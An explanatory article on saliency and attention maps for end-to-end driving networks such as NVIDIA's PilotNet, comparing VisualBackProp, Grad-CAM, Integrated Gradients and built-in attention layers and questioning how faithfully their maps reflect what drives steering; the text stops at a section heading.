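# Saliency and attention explanations of end-to-end driving networks

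## End-to-end driving networks and the maps used to explain them

An end-to-end driving network is a single neural network trained to turn camera images, or a list of nearby objects, into steering, braking or a planned path. Older self-driving software uses separate modules to detect objects, predict their movement and plan a path, and engineers can read each module's output. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) explain in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a modular system is easier to trace and debug, but its errors carry forward from module to module. An end-to-end network avoids that cascade but has no readable intermediate step where engineers can look for the cause of a mistake. Since 2016, researchers have tried to make up for this with heat maps that mark the parts of the scene that supposedly determine the output.

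### PilotNet

Much of this work starts from PilotNet, which a group at the chip maker NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) described the first version, then called DAVE-2. It takes an image 66 pixels high and 200 wide from a forward-facing camera and outputs a single number, 1/r, where r is the car's turning radius in metres. The group used 1/r instead of r because r is infinite when the car drives straight, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left turns (negative) and right turns (positive). A right turn with a radius of 200 metres gives 0.005. According to replies under NVIDIA's blog post *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, the network used only the current frame for each steering decision, and the car's standard adaptive cruise control set the speed.

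The first of the network's nine layers rescales the pixel values by a rule that training does not change. The next five are convolutional. A convolution slides a small grid of weights over the image and, at each position, multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. The grids are 5 by 5 in PilotNet's first three convolutional layers and 3 by 3 in the last two. The sum at one position, with negative values set to zero, is an activation. The activations that one grid produces over the whole image form a feature map, a small picture that is bright wherever the grid's pattern occurs. PilotNet's first convolutional layer yields 24 feature maps of 31 by 98 positions, and its fifth yields 64 maps of 1 by 18. Each of those 18 positions draws on a patch of the input 61 pixels square, almost the full height of the picture. The deepest maps therefore hold the most processed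 information but locate it least precisely in the picture.

Three fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 numbers follow, leading to the output. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input through its own weight, so the numbers no longer have a layout that matches the image. Bojarski and colleagues meant these layers to act as the steering controller, but they add that training the whole network at once leaves no clean break between the part that extracts features and the part that steers. Calculating from the layer sizes, nearly half of the network's roughly 250,000 adjustable weights, about 120,000, are in the fully connected layers. A heat map that uses only the convolutional layers therefore leaves out much of the calculation.

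PilotNet was trained by imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert driver, here a human. By late March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving. It kept only the frames in which the driver stayed in lane, sampled them at ten per second, and raised the share of curves so that the network would not favour going straight. For each frame, the training procedure compared the network's 1/r with the driver's and adjusted the weights to reduce the squared difference. The gradient, which gives the rate at which the error changes with each weight, determined the direction of adjustment. Many heat maps use the same calculation to find how fast the output changes with each input pixel.

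Recordings of competent driving contain few mistakes to recover from, so a network trained only on them would slowly drift off the road. The team therefore added images of the view from a car that had shifted sideways or rotated, each paired with a steering value that would bring the car back within two seconds. Two of the shifts came from extra cameras on the left and right. The team made the rest by warping the picture as though everything below the horizon were flat ground, which distorts poles, trees and other cars.

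The team first tested the network in a closed-loop simulator, where the network's steering determined what the next frame showed. An open-loop test only compares predictions with a recording. On a typical road drive between two towns in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98 percent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road into another.

The network was trained only on human steering, with no labels for lane lines or kerbs. When Bojarski and colleagues displayed the activations of its first two convolutional layers, these outlined the edges of an unpaved road and looked like noise for a picture of a forest. The team concluded that the network had found useful road features by itself. That conclusion is reasonable, but imitation learning favours any pattern that predicts the driver's steering, including shortcuts, which are cues that accompany the expert's action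 in the training data without being the reason for it. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a likely case that arose before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017. The team had trained the car partly on recordings from the demonstration course. When the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the track, the car failed to stay in its lanes, and retraining with different trackside objects and lighting fixed the problem. The weather had also changed that week, and driving had already got worse when the sun came out, so the effect of the banners cannot be separated from that of the weather.

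Driving networks have changed a great deal since. By 2020 PilotNet had switched from outputting a steering value to outputting a path of 100 points spaced a metre apart, because the same steering angle takes a car along different lines depending on the car's geometry, the road surface and the slope. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace the later changes: several cameras instead of one, planned paths as the usual output, and internal stages for detection, mapping and prediction that are trained to improve the final plan. They still count these systems as end-to-end because the stages are learned. Many of these networks are transformers, which consist largely of attention layers. An attention weight is a number computed inside the network that sets how much one image location or object contributes to the next layer, and the weights drawn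 over the scene form an attention map. The newest family, vision-language-action driving models, builds on a language model and often writes out its reasoning. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, list the typical inputs as six to eight cameras, written instructions and the ego state (the car's own speed, acceleration, steering angle and similar values), so a heat map over the front camera's image covers only part of the input.

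### What a bright patch can mean

Heat maps from different calculations look much alike, and it is easy to read more into one than its calculation supports. Depending on the calculation, a bright patch over a parked van may mean that the network is active there, that it gives weight to that region, or that changing the region would change the driving.

Activity is the weakest of these claims. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) presented the method NVIDIA used on PilotNet, which averages the activations in each convolutional layer and combines the averages into a map the size of the input. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network ... Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) applies this method. It starts from the places where the feature maps have the greatest activations, but later describes the marked regions as those that contribute most to the output.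 High activation doesn't guarantee a large contribution, because in the fully connected layers that follow, a strong activation may meet a weight near zero, or two strong activations may cancel. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021), a study of a small self-driving vehicle, objects that the method can hardly be said to find the region behind the output when it ignores those layers. The 2017 conclusion doesn't rest on the maps alone, however, because NVIDIA's group also tested it in an experiment.

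Attention weights directly show how much weight the network gives each region of the image, since they are part of its computation. But a high weight on a patch of road need not affect the steering. The weight multiplies the information at that location, and if later layers don't use that information, the steering stays the same. Kim and Canny (2017) made this distinction early, in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. They described the regions their attention layer highlighted as ones that "potentially" influence the steering, and added a second step to find out which of them did.

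Testing a claim about effect calls for an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of the input or network with everything else held fixed. Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce an example in which deleting a pedestrian from the image switches a driving model's decision from "Stop" to "Go". A gradient measures only the response to a very small change. If a network is already braking as hard as it can for a pedestrian, making the pedestrian slightly fainter changes nothing, so the gradient there is close to zero, even though deleting the pedestrian would release the brake. A large gradient can also accompany a small actual contribution, which is partly why Bojarski and colleagues avoided gradients.

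Confirming that a highlighted region affects the network's output does not show how the network interpreted that region. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* that saliency maps (heat maps computed after training) answer a "where" question, while a counterfactual, the smallest change to the scene that would flip the decision, answers a "what" question. On a street without lane lines, NVIDIA's maps marked the parked cars, which the 2017 paper interprets as a sign of the road's edge. That interpretation may well be right, but the map would look the same if the network had treated the cars as obstacles.

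### Faithful, plausible, and two kinds of error

The terms for judging such maps come from research on natural language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning. In driving, a plausible map marks what a person would expect a driver to look at, whether or not the network uses it, while a faithful map marks what changes the network's output.

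Suppose a car brakes at a crossing where the light is red and a pedestrian waits on the kerb, and the map marks the pedestrian but not the light. If the pedestrian is deleted from the image, the network brakes exactly as before. If the pedestrian stays and the light turns green, it drives on. Most people would find the map plausible, but it is unfaithful because the network is responding to the light. The pedestrian is a spurious region, a part of the scene that the map marks but that does not affect the output, and the light is a missed cue, which affects the output but is left unmarked.

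(Real scenes can be messier. If the network would have braked for either the light or the pedestrian alone, deleting just one of them changes nothing, and a tester who removes objects singly may wrongly dismiss both.)

Missed cues are harder to find than spurious regions. A tester can expose a spurious region by changing the few areas marked on the map, but a missed cue could be anywhere else, including in inputs that are not part of the image, such as the speed reading.

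In 2019, NVIDIA's group found that its newer networks kept improving in the simulator while driving less steadily on the road. A hint of the cause came when networks trained only to stay in lane performed perfect lane changes in simulation, on recordings where the human driver had changed lanes. The simulator produced its views with the same flat-ground warping as the training images, and the networks had learned to steer by the distortions, which revealed the human driver's path. Bojarski and colleagues found the effect even on artificial flat scenes, where it must have come from pixel-level traces that people cannot see. To measure it, they recorded the same highway twice, with the human driver close to the left edge of the lane and then close to the right, and checked whether the network followed. On their scale, 0 percent means no influence and 100 percent means the network copied the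 human's offset. Networks trained on human paths often scored above 50 percent, while those trained on hand-marked lane centres scored below 5. The group already had a saliency display in the car by 2020 and used it to look for bugs, but it found this one by noticing the odd behaviour and then intervening. A heat map probably would not have revealed the problem to a viewer, since the distortions sat on the same poles, cars and road surface that a sensible driver would look at.

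### Who wants the maps

Developers were the first to use these maps. Bojarski and colleagues designed VisualBackProp as a debugging tool that could run in real time in the car. The 2020 report explains why such tools matter: neural networks tolerate errors so well that a system with a mistake in its design or training often appears to work, but performs worse than it should. The most useful map for a developer is a faithful one that looks wrong, because it points to a fault.

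Regulators, courts and insurers usually get involved after an incident. Zablocki and colleagues expect them to need exhaustive and precise explanations, for experts with time to study them. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road and nobody sees it. They argue that investigators could determine what went wrong only from an accurate log of the car's actions and the explanations for them. An unfaithful map in that log would lead investigators to the wrong cause. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues more generally that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when faithfulness has legal consequences.

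The studies that Zablocki and colleagues review suggest that explanations build passengers' trust best when they are brief and come before the car acts, and that too much information can make people anxious. Heat maps suit this purpose because people can take them in at a glance. But a map that looks plausible without reflecting how the network decides can raise trust just as easily, and choosing among explanation methods by asking people which they prefer risks favoring such maps.

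Researchers therefore have to test by experiment whether the maps are faithful, and they have done so in several ways. Some move, mask or replace the marked parts of the image and record how the steering changes. Others delete one car or pedestrian at a time, let the network plan again, and compare the change in the plan with the attention weights. Some look for cues that affect steering or braking but do not appear on the map, mainly the car's own motion, and others force a network's attention onto different places. Some studies also rank explanation methods by a numerical score.

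## Maps computed from activations and gradients

VisualBackProp, the method NVIDIA built for PilotNet, computes its map from the network's activations. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, which come from image recognition, use gradients to measure what the network's output depends on. Two networks with the same activations can steer in opposite directions if their last layers differ, and VisualBackProp would give both the same map.

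### VisualBackProp step by step

Bojarski and colleagues wanted the fine detail of the shallow layers without their clutter, so VisualBackProp keeps detail only where the coarser deep layers also respond. The procedure reuses activations that the network has already computed in order to steer:

1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest layer's average to the size of the layer before it.
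3. Multiply the enlarged map, position by position, by the average of that earlier layer.
4. Enlarge the result and multiply again, layer by layer, until the map is the size of the input image.
5. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

A deconvolution enlarges the small map by spreading each of its numbers over all the positions the sliding grid covered to produce that number. It keeps the grid's original size and step but sets every weight to 1, so it only copies values and adds them where the copies overlap.

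As a one-dimensional example, suppose a camera image is a single row of eight pixels and the network has two convolutional layers. Each layer's grid is two positions wide and moves two positions at a time, so the shallow layer has four positions and the deep layer has two. Suppose the shallow averages are [1, 2, 0, 3] and the deep averages are [0.5, 2]. Enlarging the deep averages gives [0.5, 0.5, 2, 2]. Multiplying by the shallow averages gives [0.5, 1, 0, 6], and enlarging again gives one value per pixel, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 0, 0, 6, 6]. After division by 6, the last two pixels have the value 1 and the others are all below 0.17.

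In PilotNet the same procedure starts from just 18 numbers, the average of the fifth layer's maps.

### The flow argument

Bojarski and colleagues justify multiplying activations by treating the network as a system of pipes. Each pixel sends its value into the first layer, every connection multiplies what passes through it by a weight, and the flow ends in the last convolutional layer. A path P is one route from a pixel to that layer. If nothing is lost on the way, the contribution of pixel X is its value γ(X) times the product of the weights w along each path, summed over all paths:

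$$\phi(X)=\gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P} w_e$$

Real networks lose some of the flow because each neuron (one position in one feature map) has a bias, a constant that the flow must exceed before the neuron responds. The full definition therefore multiplies each weight by a/(a + b), the fraction of the flow that gets through, where a is the activation of the neuron at the end of the connection and b is its bias.

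Theorem 1 of the paper establishes what VisualBackProp computes instead, up to a constant c:

$$\phi_{\mathrm{VBP}}(X)=c\,\gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P} a_e$$

In the eight-pixel example every pixel has a single path. The path from the seventh pixel runs through activations of 3 and 2, which gives the 6 in the map. (The procedure as listed above has no step that multiplies by the pixel's own value, so the example leaves γ out.)

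VisualBackProp leaves out the weights. In the paper's own measure of contribution, each connection's term is the VisualBackProp term multiplied by w/(a + b). Bojarski and colleagues argue that the difference is small in practice because small grids leave few paths. They add in a footnote that the two measures might rise and fall nearly together, but leave that question to future work.

The argument about few paths is weak because the factor w/(a + b) can differ from pixel to pixel even along a single path. The networks the group tested also have many paths. With 3-by-3 grids and 32 feature maps, one pixel feeds 288 neurons in the first layer, and about 20,000 paths lead from that pixel to the second of the ten layers.

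Suppose each layer in the example has a single feature map, and the deep layer's grid has weights −5/6 and 2/3 with no bias. Applied to [1, 2] and [0, 3], these weights produce the deep activations 0.5 and 2. The shallow activation at the first position lowers the first deep activation by 0.83, and the one at the second position raises it by 1.33. VisualBackProp gives these two positions 0.5 and 1, so its map doesn't show that their effects have opposite signs.

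If the shallow activation at the first position rises from 1 to 2, the weighted sum falls below zero, the first deep activation becomes 0, and the map goes dark over the first four pixels, even though something in the first two pixels switched the deep neuron off. The map can therefore miss a cue that acts by suppressing a response. This is a deduction from the formulas, and Bojarski and colleagues don't discuss the case.

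### The steering layers are missing from the map

Even the exact measure φ stops at the last convolutional layer, and VisualBackProp uses no values from the fully connected layers after it. Replacing every weight in those layers could therefore change how the car steers while leaving the map unchanged, though this is again a deduction and not an experimental finding.

A controller added to the example multiplies the first deep activation by 1 and the second by 0. The steering value is then 0.5 and depends only on the left four pixels, yet the map peaks at the far right. Under the terms used here, the bright patch is a spurious region, and the map nearly misses the cue on the left. Swapping the controller's two weights makes the steering depend only on the right four pixels. The map stays the same, so it now happens to highlight the side that determines the steering.

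The omitted part can contain most of the network's weights. In one of the two networks in the 2016 paper, the fully connected layers hold about 2.75 million of the 3.26 million weights, calculated from the layer sizes.

The method may work better than this example suggests. Training adjusts the convolutional layers together with the controller, so the strongest features will often be ones that help predict the steering. But training doesn't necessarily remove a strong response that the controller has learned to cancel or multiply by nearly zero.

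More elaborate methods can have the same fault. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a score backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that feed into it. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) examined eight methods that pass custom scores backwards, including layer-wise relevance propagation. Of the eight, only DeepLIFT produced maps that depended on the parameters of the later layers. Researchers can check any method for this fault by replacing those parameters with random numbers and seeing whether the map changes.

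The finding by Sixt and colleagues weakens one argument for VisualBackProp. Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA cited the close resemblance between their masks and those from layer-wise relevance propagation as support. If both methods ignore the later layers, their masks would look alike whether or not they showed what determined the steering. However, the NVIDIA group used a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation with a stabilising constant of 100, which may behave differently from the variants that Sixt and colleagues tested.

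### What the maps showed

For the 2016 paper, the group trained two networks to predict the angle of the steering wheel. They used 190,000 greyscale images from driving recordings released by Udacity, an online school, and kept 20,000 for testing. The group made masks of the same image at six points in training, from a tenth of a pass through the training data to 32 passes. Over that time the masks sharpened until the lane markings stood out.

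In other test images, the masks followed the road. When the left lane marking disappeared between two consecutive frames, the bright region moved to the right marking. In shadow, the masks highlighted lane lines only in the gaps where they were visible. Horizontal markings across the road stayed dark in the masks, although the networks had learned only from steering angles. Their absence is more informative than the bright lane lines, because a simple edge detector would respond equally to both. It shows that the convolutional layers respond selectively, but because of the suppression problem it can't prove that the horizontal markings have no effect. In another scene with horizontal markings, the mask left the lane markings dark too and highlighted other cars.

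In a sharp turn where the network's steering was wrong by about 21 degrees, the mask lay on what the group calls a low-quality cue. The group reports a correlation between large errors and poor cues, but supports it with a few pictures rather than a count over the test images. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) builds a warning system on the same idea, in which a second network learns to predict the size of the steering error from VisualBackProp maps of PilotNet. The maps came from a PilotNet that was deliberately under-trained to produce plenty of errors to learn from.

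VisualBackProp's clearest advantage was speed. On a laptop graphics chip, it took 2.0 milliseconds on average to compute a mask, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation. A camera running at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, so the slower method would use most of the time available.

The best-known pictures come from PilotNet. Besides the street with the highlighted parked cars, Bojarski and colleagues show two other road scenes in their 2017 paper. One map highlights the lane lines and the bases of other cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. The other highlights the grass at the edge of the road. A photograph of the monitor in the test car also shows a partly hidden construction vehicle highlighted. As far as the team knew, PilotNet had never trained on such a vehicle, at least not from that angle.

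The map does not fully support the team's conclusion that PilotNet recognises "atypical vehicle classes". Any large object with strong edges beside the road might activate the convolutional layers, even if the network does not treat it as a vehicle and it has no effect on the steering.

All these pictures are examples the group chose to publish, and it did not report how often the maps marked something irrelevant or failed to mark a lane line. Its evidence that the marked regions matter for steering comes from the pixel-shift test, in which it moved those regions sideways and recorded PilotNet's response.

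### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM does start from the output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed it for image recognition, where the output y is usually the score for a class such as "dog", but it works for any output that has a gradient, including PilotNet's 1/r. For each feature map k in the last convolutional layer, the method calculates how fast y changes with the activation A at every position, and averages these gradients over the Z positions. That average becomes the weight α of the whole feature map. The heat map L is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero (the function called ReLU):

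$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Because the gradients pass through the fully connected layers, the saliency map can change when the controller changes. If the controller's output does not depend on one of the 64 feature maps in PilotNet's last convolutional layer, that feature map gets a weight of zero. VisualBackProp would still include it in the average.

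Selvaraju and colleagues designed the formula for classifiers. Setting negative values to zero makes sense for a class such as "dog", because it removes the parts of the picture that count against a dog. For 1/r, where positive values mean right, it keeps only what pushes the steering to the right, even if the car is turning left. The paper also describes a version that reverses the sign of the gradient to find regions whose removal would make a classifier more confident. On a steering network, that version would show what pushes the steering to the left, so a full explanation needs both maps.

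Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients over positions causes a worse problem. In the eight-pixel example, the controller's gradients are 1 for the left deep position and 0 for the right. Grad-CAM multiplies both deep activations by the average, 0.5, which gives [0.25, 1]. The map peaks on the right, as VisualBackProp's does, although the steering depends only on the left. If the controller's weights were 1 and −1, the average would be zero and the map would be blank. Such weights are natural for steering, because the same feature should often have opposite effects on the two sides. The averaging is harmless in networks that average each feature map before the output, because every position then has the same gradient, but PilotNet gives each position its own weights. The amount of distortion in Grad-CAM maps of real driving networks depends on the network, since other feature maps may compensate.

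Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues obtained 14 by 14 positions on the recognition networks they used. On PilotNet's last convolutional layer, a map would have a single row of 18 positions, and so no vertical detail. Selvaraju and colleagues sharpened their maps by multiplying them by the output of guided backpropagation, which sends gradients back to the pixels and discards negative values on the way. But Nie and Zhang (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that guided backpropagation gives almost the same picture whichever class it is supposed to explain, whereas plain gradients change a lot. A viewer can therefore learn little about the particular output from the crisp outlines in a sharpened map.

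Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness on 2,510 photographs by masking patches and recording how the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the map values was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. A map that ranked every patch correctly would have a correlation of 1, so both methods did fairly poorly, though Grad-CAM did better.

Even so, the method can reveal a shortcut. The group trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the group balanced the pictures and retrained the network, accuracy on a fairer test set rose from 82 to 90 percent. The retraining is convincing evidence of the shortcut because it changed the suspected cause and improved the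 result.

Driving papers often use Grad-CAM only as supporting evidence. Song and Hwang (2026), in *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets*, propose a new way to pretrain the part of a planner that turns camera images into a bird's-eye view of the scene. They mention that Grad-CAM highlights vehicles and pedestrians, which makes the map plausible, but their main evidence is the predicted collision rate. The pretraining cut that rate from 0.51 to 0.19 percent on VAD-Tiny, a compact end-to-end planner, but raised it from 0.31 to 0.40 percent on the larger VAD-Base.

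### Integrated Gradients

A plain gradient misses any cue whose effect has levelled off, such as a pedestrian when the car is already braking fully. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero. In the driving example, x can represent how clearly the pedestrian shows in the image, and f how hard the car brakes.

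Their solution is to choose a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black picture, and to add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image. For pixel i and a network F, the formula is:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+t\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the braking example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the pedestrian's attribution is 1, the entire change in braking. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum of 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximates the integral.

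Integrated Gradients also gives the correct result in the eight-pixel example. The steering doesn't depend on the four pixels on the right, so their gradients are zero everywhere along the line and their attributions are zero.

The choice of baseline is the most serious of the remaining difficulties for driving. The factor (x − x′) is zero for any pixel that has the same value as the baseline, so with a black baseline a black pixel gets no attribution however much the network relies on it. A dark car at night or a black tyre will look less important than it is. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the network's score is near zero. That works well for a dog classifier, where a low score means that there is no dog, but a steering network's output of zero is a decision to drive straight ahead.

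On a straight road, the left lane line may push the steering to the right and the right lane line may push it to the left by the same amount. If the network outputs zero for both this image and the baseline, then by completeness the attributions must sum to zero. A map that adds signed values over a region containing both lines could then show nothing there, even though the network depends on both, so absolute values are safer to display.

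When cues interact, the way credit is divided among them is partly a convention. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley-Shubik, another reasonable method, splits it equally. Suppose a planner drives at the lower of two speeds, one set by the car ahead and one by the coming bend. If the car sets the lower speed, the map could mark only the car, even though the bend would limit the speed as soon as the car moved off.

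### Integrated Gradients and left-hand traffic

In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) used Integrated Gradients to study how PilotNet and ResNet, a deeper network, adapt from American roads to Australian ones, where cars keep left. They trained each network on either original or mirrored American images, then tested it on Australian highways before and after further training ("fine-tuning") on 30,000 Australian frames. For a random sample of test images, they detected the lane lines and measured the share of saliency to the left of the lane, within it and to the right.

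| Network and training | Left | Centre | Right | Mean squared steering error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet, American images | 25.3% | 42.2% | 32.5% | 343.59 |
| PilotNet, mirrored images | 74.97% | 21% | 4.42% | 930.03 |
| PilotNet, American images, then fine-tuned | 41.16% | 48.46% | 10.3% | 4.17 |
| PilotNet, mirrored images, then fine-tuned | 53.35% | 27% | 19.2% | 3.51 |
| ResNet, American images | 16.14% | 32.08% | 51.77% | 359.57 |
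| ResNet, mirrored images | 64.92% | 15.9% | 19.17% | 824.27 |
| ResNet, American images, then fine-tuned | 43.95% | 27.1% | 28.93% | 4.18 |
| ResNet, mirrored images, then fine-tuned | 52.19% | 27.94% | 19.85% | 3.88 |

Mehraban and colleagues interpret the leftward shift after fine-tuning as a sign of successful adaptation. But the networks whose maps have the largest share on the left also have the worst steering errors, and for those networks they interpret the shift as over-compensation, perhaps caused by mirrored signs. A large share on the left could mean either adaptation or over-compensation, so they rely on the steering errors to distinguish the two.

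Steering angles with the wrong sign could also explain the bad results. A straight line fitted to the mirrored PilotNet's predictions against the correct angles has a slope of −0.47, so the network tended to steer the wrong way. The paper describes mirroring the images but doesn't mention reversing their steering angles. If the angles kept their original signs, the network learned to turn left for bends to the right. A heat map that shows only where the saliency falls can look the same whether the network uses the left lane line correctly or backwards.

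### Maps for planners with many cameras

Newer planners complicate the calculation because they take in several images and output a whole path. Gradient methods need a single number to explain, so whoever computes the map has to choose how to reduce the path to one number, and different choices can give different maps.

In *TuringPAI*, XPeng's Foundation Model Team (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to the planned path of a vision-language-action driving model that the Chinese carmaker intends for its customers' cars. The model takes four consecutive frames from each of seven cameras and plans six seconds of driving as 72 points. The team tested whether a version that compresses the visual information before passing it to the language model still relies on the same things as the full version. The compressed version was within 1.2 percent of the full one on the standard measures of path error.

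The maps of the two versions looked broadly alike. In a left turn by day, both marked the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. In a left turn at night, both marked the traffic signal and the rear of the vehicle in front. The compressed model's map also marked a road user at the front left who was much fainter in the other map. The team cautiously suggests that this road user may be an additional cue. They could test this by deleting the road user from the images and planning again.

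The team presents the comparison as qualitative, and it covers two scenes in the main text and five more in an appendix. The maps show only the last of the four frames, so any influence of the earlier frames, which contain the information about movement, isn't visible. Both night maps were weaker in the dark parts of the scene. That may reflect what the model relies on, but the team doesn't specify the baseline, and if it was black, the formula alone would produce much the same effect.

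According to *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), gradient-based maps are also limited in driving because they highlight only the most prominent influence, although several factors usually shape a driving decision.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, avoid gradients altogether. They divide the images from six cameras into small regions, replace some of them with a neutral value, and run the planner again. If ŷ is the original path and S a set of regions, one part of the score is the distance between the original path and the path the planner produces without S:

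$$F_{\mathrm{nec}}(S)=\lVert \hat y(V\setminus S)-\hat y\rVert_2$$

V is the set of all regions. The other part of the score is higher the closer the path planned from S alone is to the original path. The score reduces a path to one number and directly measures the effect of a large change. Each map requires many runs of the planner, which Yang and colleagues reduce by ranking groups of neighbouring regions before examining the regions within each group.

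They then tested whether the map looks different when the network is about to make a mistake, a question NVIDIA's group had raised with a few pictures. For three planners on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, they measured how concentrated each map was overall, how spread out it was within each camera's view, and how unevenly it was distributed among the cameras. Together, these three measures scored 0.77 at distinguishing planned paths that would hit something from those that would not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The number and arrangement of objects in the scene scored between 0.55 and 0.64 on their own, so the maps contain information beyond how crowded the road is. The link between the map measures and the size of the path error was weaker, with a correlation of about 0.3.

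The test was open loop, and the score fell to 0.67 when Yang and colleagues made the maps with a different method, RISE. The result also concerns only the overall shape of a map, so a map could be concentrated in a way that predicts a collision and still mark the wrong car.

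## Attention layers built into the driving network

An attention layer is part of the driving network. It multiplies the information from each part of the image by a weight before the next layer uses it, so different weights can produce different steering. VisualBackProp, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients are instead applied to a finished network and don't affect its steering. Displaying the attention weights as a map takes almost no extra computation, and the map shows numbers the network used. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention is therefore a more trustworthy explanation than a map computed afterwards.

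### Kim and Canny's steering network

Kim and Canny kept PilotNet's five convolutional layers and added an attention layer and a recurrent network after them. A recurrent network carries a memory, the hidden state h, from one video frame to the next. The convolutional layers turn an image of 80 by 160 pixels into a grid of 10 by 20 positions, each with a feature vector x of 64 numbers.

For every frame t, a small trained layer computes a score s for each of the 200 positions from its feature vector and the hidden state left by the previous frame. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights α:

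$$s_{t,i}=f_{\mathrm{attn}}(x_{t,i},h_{t-1}),\qquad \alpha_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(s_{t,i})}{\sum_{j=1}^{200}\exp(s_{t,j})}$$

With only three positions, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so one position can gain weight only if others lose it. Because the scores depend on h, the same image can produce different maps after different preceding frames.

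Earlier attention models summed the weighted feature vectors, which here would give a single vector of 64 numbers. Kim and Canny instead concatenated the 200 weighted vectors into 12,800 numbers and found that this made the predictions significantly more accurate. Summing discards where each feature came from, and steering depends on which side of the image a lane line is on. The network also computes a single number β between 0 and 1 from h and multiplies all 12,800 numbers by it. The output layer predicts 1/r from the scaled features and the current hidden state.

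A training penalty was meant to spread the attention weights over different parts of the image during a 20-frame sequence. It subtracts each position's total weight over the sequence from 1, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by a constant λ. As printed in the paper, the penalty can't affect training, because the weights in each frame sum to 1 and the sum over the 200 positions is therefore always 200 − 20 = 180. Each difference was probably meant to be squared, which would penalize uneven weights. The published attention maps do get wider as λ rises from 0 to 10 and 20.

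The recordings came from three sources: about 7 hours of highway and city driving from the company Comma.ai, about 1 hour of highway driving from a Hyundai research centre (HCE), and about 8 hours of urban driving from Udacity. The table gives the average steering error on the test recordings, in degrees.

| Network | Comma.ai | HCE | Udacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same convolutional layers, fully connected layers, no attention | 2.54 | 1.27 | 4.12 |
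| Same convolutional layers, recurrent network, no attention | 2.58 | 1.57 | 4.15 |
| With attention, λ = 0 | 2.52 | 1.18 | 4.15 |
| With attention, λ = 10 | 2.56 | 1.25 | 4.17 |
| With attention, λ = 20 | 2.44 | 1.20 | 4.19 |

Kim and Canny conclude that attention does not degrade control accuracy. The table supports this for open-loop steering error, the average gap between the predicted angle and the human driver's. The network never steered a real or simulated car, so its small errors could not build up. It also didn't control speed or braking, and the data excluded frames in which the car was almost stationary. The networks used for comparison performed poorly on new recordings. All five had training errors of about half a degree or less, but errors of more than 4 degrees on the Udacity test recordings.

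Changing λ barely affected the steering error but visibly changed the maps. The size of the bright area in these maps therefore depends partly on the developers' choice of λ.

### Why a high weight need not mean a strong influence

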